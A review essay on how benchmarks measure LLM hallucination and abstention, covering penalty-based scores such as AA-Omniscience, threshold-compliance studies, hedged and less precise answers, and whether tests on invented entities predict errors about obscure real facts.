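Many hard questions with short, documented answers already exist. Wei and colleagues collected SimpleQA's questions to cause errors in the GPT-4 models of 2024, and SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question version that removes many of the original's wrong labels and repetitive topics. Kalai and colleagues point out that people often quote SimpleQA's accuracy as its main result, which Wei and colleagues did not intend.

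Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, makes the penalty part of the main score in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these fields partly because the fields account for 44% of American wages, whereas earlier tests had relied more on trivia.

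An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each question had to have one short, exact answer that an expert might know without having seen a particular document, and the agent revised or discarded questions that didn't meet this standard. For example, it began with "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, and narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

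The models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This rule is looser than a stated confidence threshold. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

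| Grade | Example | Points | Effect on the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | +1 | Not counted |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 | Lowers it |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 | Raises it |
| Not attempted | Says it is not certain of the value | 0 | Lowers it |

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses (so *p* is no longer a probability here), the two main measures are

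$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and has a penalty of 1 for each error, so its threshold is 50%. A partly right answer scores the same as no answer. A model that knows a figure only roughly therefore gets no credit for a rough answer, but it avoids the penalty if that answer is accurate and nearly complete.

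The test was very hard when it appeared in November 2025. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

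### What a low hallucination rate can mean

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, but its own hallucination rate must be much higher than 4%. If it answers 79% of the questions correctly and its score is 67, it answers about 12% wrongly. Wrong answers therefore make up about 57% of the 21% that it doesn't get right (or between 51% and 63%, since the published figures are rounded).

This isn't a contradiction, because the rate excludes every question the model answers correctly. The table shows three hypothetical models on 1,000 questions, the last with figures similar to Claude Fable 5.2's. For simplicity, it omits partly right answers.

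| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows much, answers carefully | 600 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 58 | 97% |
| Knows little, refuses nearly everything | 20 | 39 | 941 | 4% | −2 | 34% |
| Knows most, answers boldly | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 67 | 87% |

The first two models have the same hallucination rate, but one declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, while the other declines almost every question and is usually wrong when it answers. Accuracy clearly distinguishes the two, so the hallucination rate means little without it.

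Similarly, when the test first came out, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, at 26%, even though it gave more wrong answers than right ones. It was right on only 16% of the questions. It was wrong on 26% of the remaining 84%, which is about 22% of all the questions.

Claude Fable 5.2's scores put an upper limit on how many questions the Gemini 4 models got right. It holds the top three places on the index, in different settings, with 67, 65 and 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would have scored higher than 64 if it had got more than about two-thirds of the questions right, so the Gemini models must have got fewer right than that. They could have answered nearly two-thirds correctly and declined most of the rest, or answered very few and declined almost everything. LFM3-1.7B probably refused nearly everything, because a model of that size can store few facts.

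Even the index depends on the choice of penalty. In the table, the bold model beats the careful one by 67 to 58. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the careful model would lead by 55 to 43, and the order changes at a penalty of about 1.8. Someone using a model to jog their memory might prefer the bold one, while a pharmacist would surely prefer the careful one. This is a good reason to publish scores at several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but AA-Omniscience uses only one.

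### Whether models obey the rule

A stated penalty is only useful if models respond to it. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold went up, with one exception, but they did not abstain enough. Their average scores ran from −0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5 with a penalty of 3 points, and from −1.01 to −1.50 with a penalty of 9, so each model would have done better by declining every question.

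The most detailed study of this problem, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), tested 12 versions of four smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 short factual questions, using the reward wording from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, all 12 scored below a model that always abstains. A model that misjudges what it knows could follow the rule and still score badly, so Moon varied the threshold to see whether the models' decisions changed.

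Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model decline more questions, but the 12 models' average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At *t* = 0.75, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. The threshold therefore had much less effect than offering the words "I abstain". The models had little room to abstain more once they were above 90%, but even in four larger or different models that abstained on 38–66% of questions, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points.

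Models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions, declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. A model that follows the rule and whose confidence in an answer stays the same can't do this. Across five thresholds, Moon found such inconsistencies on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version of OLMo 3.

To test whether the models' difficulty was in estimating their chances of being right, Moon showed them an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They did somewhat better when the same choice didn't involve a real question, so seeing their own answer may have distracted them from the arithmetic.

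Taking the decision away from the models helped somewhat. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and counted an answer only if its corrected estimate was above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, roughly as it should. But a correction based on one set of questions could fail on another. When Moon applied the TriviaQA correction to PopQA, the scores at *t* = 0.75 were worse than the score for always abstaining.

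Small open models are weaker evidence about the systems most people use, and the leading models in the earlier experiment clearly did react to the threshold. But a model can react to the threshold without following it accurately. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at only 10%. A model can therefore get a good penalized score because the wording of the test happens to suit its usual tendency to answer or decline. This would show up only if the model were tested at several thresholds instead of with one fixed instruction.

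### Half-known facts in a shared set of questions

Unlike AbstentionBench, these tests include half-known facts, and the double-checking experiment gives some idea of how often. When GPT-5 had to abstain unless its two answers agreed, its share of correct answers fell by 7 points. In most of those cases, its recall was presumably unstable, and it had given the right answer only one of the two times. Grok 4's share of correct answers fell by 13 points. GPT-5 still got 14% of the questions wrong after the check, mostly by making the same mistake twice.

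But neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience identifies which facts are half-known to a model, and the proportion must differ between models. LFM3-1.7B probably never learned most of the facts in AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.2 answers most of the questions correctly, and a fair number of the facts it misses may be half-known. The two models' hallucination rates on the same questions would then measure how they handle quite different kinds of gaps in knowledge.

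Two models can also have the same hallucination rate but make most of their errors on different kinds of questions. Suppose each gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and the other 500 cover 200 half-known facts and 300 unknown ones. One model answers 180 of the half-known questions and 20 of the unknown ones wrongly. The other answers 20 of the half-known questions and 180 of the unknown ones wrongly. Both have 200 errors, a hallucination rate of 40% and an index of 30, so their published scores would not show the difference. The first model would pass most tests that use invented people but mislead its users about real ones.

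Asking each question once adds to the problem. Jackson and colleagues justify a single pass by showing that the index barely changed when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. But many individual answers could change from run to run while the index stays the same.

A less obvious weakness is that a penalty of 1 strongly discourages pure invention but only weakly discourages errors on half-known facts. Under the formula above, the expected loss from a bad guess depends on how far the model's chance of being right falls below the threshold. At *t* = 0.5, guessing the treaty's date with a 45% chance of success loses 0.1 points on average, while guessing an unknown fact with a 1% chance loses 0.98. If the model's chance on the treaty rose to 55%, it would gain by stating one year flatly, even though it would still be wrong almost half the time. Larger penalties discourage such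 guesses more, and at *t* = 0.9 the guess at 45% would lose 4.5 points on average, but Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that models do worst under those rules.

Defenders of the approach have good replies to some of these objections. A single set of questions makes it easier to compare models than a set built around one model's half-known facts, and it avoids the repeated sampling needed to find those facts. The penalty also applies wherever a model is unsure, whatever the reason, which suits users because a wrong date is no more useful to them if the model half-knew the right one.

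There is little sign so far that developers have trained on the published questions. Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

The reply about comparison is stronger than the one about the penalty. Someone choosing a model needs to know how many right and wrong answers it gives on questions like their own, and a shared set measures that well. The penalty can improve behaviour on half-known facts only if a model can tell its shaky answers from its sound ones, which some researchers doubt. The penalty also can't show where the remaining errors are. Finding them would require sorting the same questions by how well each model knows them and reporting the results separately. This would keep the shared set but bring back the repeated sampling.

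## The case for hedged and less precise answers instead of refusals

Even with a penalty for wrong answers, a model asked about the treaty of 1871 can only name a year, which will be wrong slightly more often than not, or decline, which gives the user no information. Yet all 20 of its sampled answers fell between 1870 and 1872. The answer "the early 1870s" would be right every time, and "possibly 1871, but I'm not sure" would at least alert the user to check. Some researchers therefore think tests on half-known facts shouldn't force a choice between answering and abstaining, because a refusal withholds the partial information the model has. That information can be substantial. Wallat and colleagues found that models' accuracy at dating historical events dropped by 27% or more when they had to give the day instead of just the year.

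### A ladder of correct answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built a test around this idea in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, called GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". In their main example, ChatGPT was asked when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers in December 2023 included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so an ordinary test would mark all three wrong, although the model had apparently learned the year.

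GRANOLA QA instead gives each question a ladder of correct answers, from the most precise to the least. The grader looks for the most precise rung that the response matches. A match on any rung counts towards accuracy. A second score, informativeness, gives less credit for lower rungs:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

Here *i* is the rung's number, counting from the top, and *λ* sets how quickly the credit shrinks. Wrong answers and refusals earn nothing. The table applies this formula to Bils with *λ* = 0.5. The decade is an extra rung, and the chances of being right are invented.

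| Form of answer | Credit if right | Chance of being right | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date (December 1, 1958) | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Month and year (December 1958) | 0.61 | 20% | 0.12 |
| Year (1958) | 0.37 | 85% | 0.31 |
| Decade (the 1950s) | 0.22 | 99% | 0.22 |

This model should give the year. An answer one level less precise is worth giving only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than *e*^*λ*, which is about 1.65 here. Going from the month to the year raises the chance more than fourfold, but going from the year to the decade hardly raises it. A larger *λ* would require a greater increase to justify a vaguer answer, so test builders have to choose *λ* to suit the use, as they do with a penalty.

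To make the ladders, the researchers took 12,452 questions from an existing dataset and looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, a public database. They had Google's PaLM 2-L write coarser versions of each answer. One birthplace, for example, went from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. They checked the answers to 124 of the questions by hand and found no factual errors, though a few answers were useless, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

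### Decoding with response aggregation

A ladder doesn't help if models always aim for the top rung. The same researchers proposed a remedy called Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG, which has two steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Give the answers to a language model and ask what they have in common. It returns the most informative answer that is consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

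The three dates for Bils reduce to "1958", and the treaty answers would reduce to something like "between 1870 and 1872". Taking more samples, or making them more random, produces more disagreement, which makes the final answer vaguer but safer.

The reported gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy is the difference between two ways of marking DRAG's answers, one that accepts any level of precision and one that accepts only the most precise. With ordinary decoding, the same change in marking added only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave precise answers, right or wrong. The difference between DRAG and ordinary decoding is smaller, as the results for the medium-sized PaLM 2 model show. The first column is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the published figures.

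| Method | Right and precise | Right but coarser | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 45% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 39% | 5% | 20% | 35–37% |
| DRAG | 37% | 20% | 7% | 35–37% |

DRAG removed about as many errors as letting the model decline to answer, with about a third as many refusals. But it also led the model to give less precise answers to some questions it would otherwise have got exactly right.

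DRAG made the most difference for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, accuracy on the most specific answer fell steeply, while accuracy at any level of detail levelled off. The researchers infer that models have coarse knowledge of rare subjects rather than none, but they note that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model whose training data never mentioned a person can still give "Russia" as the birthplace because the name sounds Russian. It might give that answer every time, in which case repeated sampling wouldn't reveal that it was guessing.

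### Longer answers, and whether models adjust by themselves

PaLM 2 is long out of date, but *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extended the idea to long texts such as biographies, where one doubtful date shouldn't rule out the whole answer. The method splits a text into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes a chosen confidence threshold, and the model then joins the claims back into a text.

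This requires a measure of how much information a vaguer text keeps. Goren and colleagues score a claim from 0 to 1 by how far it narrows down the possibilities. For example, Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28.

The paper compares methods at the same amount of retained information, using five models and two sets of questions. Its method produced a lower share of unsupported claims than an adapted version of DRAG, by 16 percentage points on one set and 26 on the other. It also beat telling the model to be as specific as its confidence allowed, by 12 and 10 points. An automated fact-checker decided which claims had support on Wikipedia, and vague claims may be easier to support, so part of the improvement could come from the way claims were checked.

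Models don't seem to give less precise answers by themselves when they are less sure. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic measure of how coarse a text is. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and the same sentence with "the United States" scores 55. Across open models' answers to 16,689 questions, wrong answers averaged 66.0 and right ones 69.6, so the models were slightly more specific when they were wrong. The questions they got wrong also called for more specific answers, which could explain much of the difference. Still, a model that became vaguer as it became less sure would show the opposite pattern.

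### How ordinary graders treat near misses

Most graders have no scale of accepted answers from precise to rough, and their rules for rough answers can be odd. Wei and colleagues' grading instructions for SimpleQA include a question about how many citations a paper has, whose correct answer is 120k. An answer must be right to the last significant figure, so any number that rounds to 120k is accepted. *SimpleQA Verified* replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question, such as 118k to 122k for this one.

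| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 120k | Correct | Correct |
| 115k | Correct | Wrong |
| 113k | Wrong | Wrong |
| 100k | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Around 100k" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Graders mark "100k" as wrong but "around 100k" as not attempted, although the figure is the same. "The early 1870s" would presumably also count as not attempted, since it neither gives the year nor contradicts it. A true and useful answer would earn the same as "I don't know". Under both sets of instructions, graders still mark a wrong answer as wrong if the model hedges it.

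The newer ranges depend on the kind of number. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. The old grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282, but the new one accepts it. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another factuality benchmark, also sets ranges. For a boiling point of 206 °C, it accepts anything from 203 to 206 °C.

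A model grading answers without firm rules can be too lenient. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes one that correctly calculated a difference of 278 but accepted a citation's figure of 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Some researchers ask for leniency. The instructions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) accept 47.5 kg for "approximately 50 kg" and, more surprisingly, "volcanic eruption" for "volcanic ash". A model that knows a fact roughly can be expected to give near misses, so how much it seems to know from the same answers could depend on the grader.

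### Hallucination as confident error

A model can also keep the precise answer but state it less firmly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning false information stated without suitable qualification. On this view, a wrong year that the model offers as a guess is a hypothesis for the user to check.

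For this to work, the hedges have to carry information. Yona, Geva and Matias call their goal "faithful uncertainty", which means that the wording of each claim should match the model's own uncertainty about it. They compare two quantities. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, which in practice another language model estimates. For a response with *m* claims,

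$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\,\text{decisiveness}_j - \text{confidence}_j\,\right|$$

The table applies this to the treaty, with invented values for decisiveness.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was signed in 1871." | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "Possibly 1871, but I'm not sure." | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| "It was signed in the early 1870s." | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

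A hedge and a less precise answer can therefore be equally faithful. Current models do badly on a version of the faithfulness measure that weights all confidence levels equally. They typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5.

Yona, Geva and Matias think faithful hedging is easier to achieve than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect that it might well have given a different answer, while eliminating errors would require it to identify which of its answers are correct.

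### What refusing costs

Their case also depends on how many right answers a model loses by refusing whenever it might be wrong. They estimated this by simulating 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew each answer's confidence score at random, mostly high for right answers and mostly low for wrong ones, with a large overlap. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71, meaning that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one in 71% of pairs.

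Next, they withheld every answer below a confidence threshold and raised the threshold step by step. At each step they recorded the percentages of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. Plotting one against the other shows how many right answers are lost for each reduction in wrong ones. Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Fewer right answers were lost with better discrimination, as the table shows for 100 questions, 75 of which the model would get right if it answered them all.

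| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | About 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | Under 5% | Over 71 | 5 | Under 7% |

The problem looks worse in the last column than in the headline figure. Even after declining 59 questions, the first model is wrong in about one of every eight answers it gives. Under the same distributions, lowering that error rate to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of its right answers. The first errors are easier to remove, since cutting wrong answers from 25% to 15% of all questions would mean discarding only about 13% of the right ones.

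Real models seem to fall within this range. Yona, Geva and Matias cite AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 from earlier studies of factual questions, including an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Most of those figures are for GPT-4-era models. The exact trade-off also depends on the shapes of the two distributions, since two models can have the same AUROC while one makes many more errors that are obviously doubtful.

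They also plot results from SimpleQA Verified, where no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and was right on 55.9% of those, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and was right on 54.1%. This is weaker evidence than the simulation suggests, because the two models know different amounts. The plot doesn't show how many right answers either would lose by becoming more cautious.

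### Objections and replies

When a model hedges instead of refusing, the user has to make the trade-off between trust and usefulness. Yona, Geva and Matias say that the trade-off "dissolves", which is less accurate. The first simulated model declined 59 questions, of which it would have got 39 right and 20 wrong. If it had hedged on all of them instead, the user would have received 59 answers, about two-thirds of them right. Someone who can check those answers is better off with them than with 59 refusals, but a pharmacist who needs a dose now may not be.

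Many users may prefer decisive answers, which could be partly why models give them. But a hedge can apply to just one date or line of code, and there is some evidence that people accept this kind of caution. In Goren and colleagues' comparison, human and model judges generally preferred the less specific texts to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied between models. Those texts were vaguer rather than hedged, however, and readers may disagree about what a hedge means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedging phrase a spread of perceived confidence instead of a single value, but it takes those spreads from a group of language models, not from people.

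A model could also hedge every answer equally. Its answers might be well calibrated overall, but the user couldn't tell which ones to doubt. The faithfulness measure detects this because it compares wording and confidence claim by claim. It is less able to detect a model that has learned to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, because such a model would look faithful on most half-known facts without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias list this as an open problem. A related problem is that a fixed set of example hedges used in training goes out of date as the model learns, much as labels for half-known facts do.

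The most important objection for half-known facts is that hedging can't help when a model is sure and wrong. Suppose the model wrongly answered 1872 in all 20 attempts. A flat "1872" would then be perfectly faithful, and DRAG would return 1872 as well. Yona, Geva and Matias call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them, and Goren and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. This is a serious limitation, because Tan and colleagues found that such consistent errors did not become rarer as models grew. A model that places Obama's birth in Chicago may do so every time. Hedges and ladders therefore work best when the model's knowledge is unstable or rough, and help much less when it has attached the wrong fact to the right subject.

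Better probes of a model's internal activity might find a signal that separates true answers from false ones, which would let the model refuse to give false answers while withholding far fewer true ones. Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that one signal could cover every obscure fact, but they don't rule it out.

### Whether newer scores weaken the conjecture

They also conjecture that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts rather than from getting better at telling which facts they know. High accuracy alone can't show which of these improved. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, according to Artificial Analysis, but it may just know more than earlier models.

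Two models with about the same accuracy make a better comparison. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had an index of 13, so it must have answered about 41% wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% correctly and had an index of 33, which means about 22% of its answers were wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as the first simulated model, it would have had to give up about 18% of its right answers to reduce its wrong answers that much, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 45%. Since accuracy didn't fall, the newer model either separates them better than the simulated model or has learned enough new facts to make up the loss.

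To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same model on the same questions with and without pressure to guess. The research group Epoch AI already does the first half, running *SimpleQA Verified* with a prompt that calls it "a guessing game, not a test" and says there is no penalty for errors. Repeating the run with a penalty would show how many right answers a model loses when it becomes cautious. This would also help to interpret the Gemini 4 models' hallucination rate of 4%. If they lost few right answers to reach that rate, the result would be hard to reconcile with the conjecture.

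The best controlled evidence so far supports the conjecture. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral, with simply withholding the original model's least confident answers. Both approaches answered the same number of questions. On average across three open models and three sets of questions, the original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions that each approach declined. The trained models made fewer errors only because they answered more questions correctly, not because they were better at choosing which ones to decline.

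Those experiments used open models, one with only 7 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that Google has found something better for Gemini. The Gemini scores cast doubt on the idea that models have hardly improved at recognising what they know. They are much weaker evidence about whether near-perfect separation is possible, and even Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

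## Whether models treat rare real things as they treat invented ones

A program can generate the names of thousands of nonexistent conferences or beetles in a few minutes, and a model should decline to describe any of them. Half-known facts take far more work to find, because researchers have to look for them separately in each model. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model's behaviour with invented things predicts its behaviour with obscure real ones. If it does, tests that use invented things are enough, and the category missing from AbstentionBench hardly matters.

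A test on invented items could predict errors about obscure real things in two senses. It might rank models correctly, so that the model that makes up the least about invented items also makes the fewest errors about real ones. It might also give the right error level, so that a model that fails 5% of the test would be wrong about 5% of the time on real things. The ranking is enough for someone choosing between two models, but a pharmacist deciding whether to use a model at all needs the error level.

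### Invented papers and niche papers

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, compared the two kinds of item directly. Most of their benchmark consists of longer conversations in which models have to cite sources, but they also wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven categories. Four of the categories form two matched pairs: invented and niche artworks, and invented and niche research papers. The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists and hung in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. (The other three categories, in geography, history and science, mix invented facts with extremely obscure ones, so they can't separate the two.)

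The researchers used the same question templates for the rare real item and the invented one in each pair. For papers, they asked for the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier. One niche question asked for the DOI of a study, cited six times, of people who donated blood plasma after having COVID-19. A question about an invented paper asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".

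In both art and research, models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and had more trouble with the niche ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap "pronounced" and suggest that it comes from traces in the training data. An invented paper has no traces there, whereas a niche paper's title may appear in a few reference lists. That is enough for the model to treat the paper as real but not to supply its DOI. The model then has some chance of guessing right, and its training has rewarded guessing.

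Their longer conversations provide some support for this explanation. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered research questions without web search, the automated judge couldn't match the cited source to a real one for 28.1% of claims. For 73.8% of claims, the cited source didn't support the claim. So for at least about 46% of claims, the model cited a real source that didn't support what it said. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is at least about 45%. The judge failed a claim if any part lacked support, but it agreed with human annotators on 88% of these decisions. Paper titles appear all over the web, while the details often appear only in the full text, so a model trained on this material would know many papers by name only.

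The short-question experiment is small. It compares 100 invented items with 100 niche ones, and a rate near 50% in a category of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The titles may also differ in style. The real plasma paper has a long, clumsy title that ends with "identification of basic criteria for optimal donor selection", while the invented title reads smoothly and is made up of fashionable physics words. A model might decline to answer about the invented paper because its title sounds made up. The size of the gap also varies with the model. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

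### Abstention rates that rise and fall together

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. Their benchmark contains 62,411 invented concepts, which they made from real ones in two ways:

- To make a term, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words, some of them blends. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
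- To make a name, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category. "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" became a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

They then searched for each of the 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and threw out the 31,001 that appeared at least once. A later web search on a sample of 2,260 suggested that 4.6% of the remaining concepts exist, but removing these barely changed the results.

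Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of questions about invented concepts on which a model doesn't abstain. Among the six models they ran on the whole benchmark, this rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of a sample of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 42% when asked what they meant.

To test whether these results carry over to rare real concepts, the researchers collected 2,193 concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and about 2,000 common ones with at least 500. They asked eight models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and what date and place were associated with it. The models were the original six plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma, so the match counts show directly how often each concept appeared in its training data. Treating terms and names separately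 gave 64 pairs of abstention rates (8 models × 4 question types × 2 kinds of concept). The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts and at 0.306 with those for common ones.

The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, including admitting uncertainty, asking for context and suggesting that the user meant something else. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the median difference in the mix of types was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

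This is good evidence that a model's general readiness to abstain carries over from invented things to rare ones. It doesn't show how often models are wrong about the rare ones, because the researchers didn't check the answers, and a description of a rare real conference, unlike one of an invented conference, may be correct. The correlation also doesn't measure the gap in abstention rates. If every model abstained 30 points less often on rare concepts than on invented ones, the correlation would be the same as if there were no gap. A correlation of 0.777 also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. The correlation between invented things and obscure facts in EHQ-3000 has the same limits.

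### Ranks and error levels

The table shows how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. It gives error rates for three hypothetical models.

| Model | Makes something up about an invented item | Gives a wrong answer about a half-known fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 80% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and the two columns are perfectly correlated. But each model is wrong four times as often about half-known facts as about invented ones. A hospital that accepted error rates of up to 10% would approve A and B after a test on invented items, but neither would meet its standard on half-known facts. Fan and colleagues would find a gap in all three models, while Jung and Gonen would find a perfect correlation, so their results don't contradict each other.

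Results in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) suggest that we can't test models on invented items and multiply by a fixed factor, such as four, to predict how they treat rare real ones. *HalluLens* tested 13 models, all now old, on two sets of invented things. The first has 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, made by mixing the words of real names and checking the results against databases. The second has 1,950 names of businesses, events and products. Two language models proposed these names, a third combined them, and any that a web search found were dropped. The tests measured how often each model wrote as if the thing existed.

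The same 13 models also answered 5,000 short questions about real facts from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report refusals and correct answers, so we can calculate the hallucination rate in its usual sense, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. This is the natural figure to compare with the rate for invented items, since both measure how often a model answers when it doesn't produce a right answer. The table shows six of the models.

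| Model | Invented species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products | Average of the two | Hallucination rate on real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 42% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 86% | 91% |

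The models rank fairly similarly on invented items and real facts. Of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen models, 66 are in the same order by average score on invented items and by hallucination rate on real facts. The two invented sets agree with each other on slightly fewer pairs, 62.

The rate at which a model accepts invented things is a poor estimate of its hallucination rate on real ones. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o accepted invented things about equally often, at 40% and 42%. But when they failed to answer a real question correctly, Haiku gave a wrong answer 23% of the time and GPT-4o 91% of the time. Across all 13 models, the rate on real facts was between 0.6 and 2.7 times the rate on invented items. Scaling GPT-4o's rate on invented items by Haiku's ratio would give an expected hallucination rate of about 24% on real facts.

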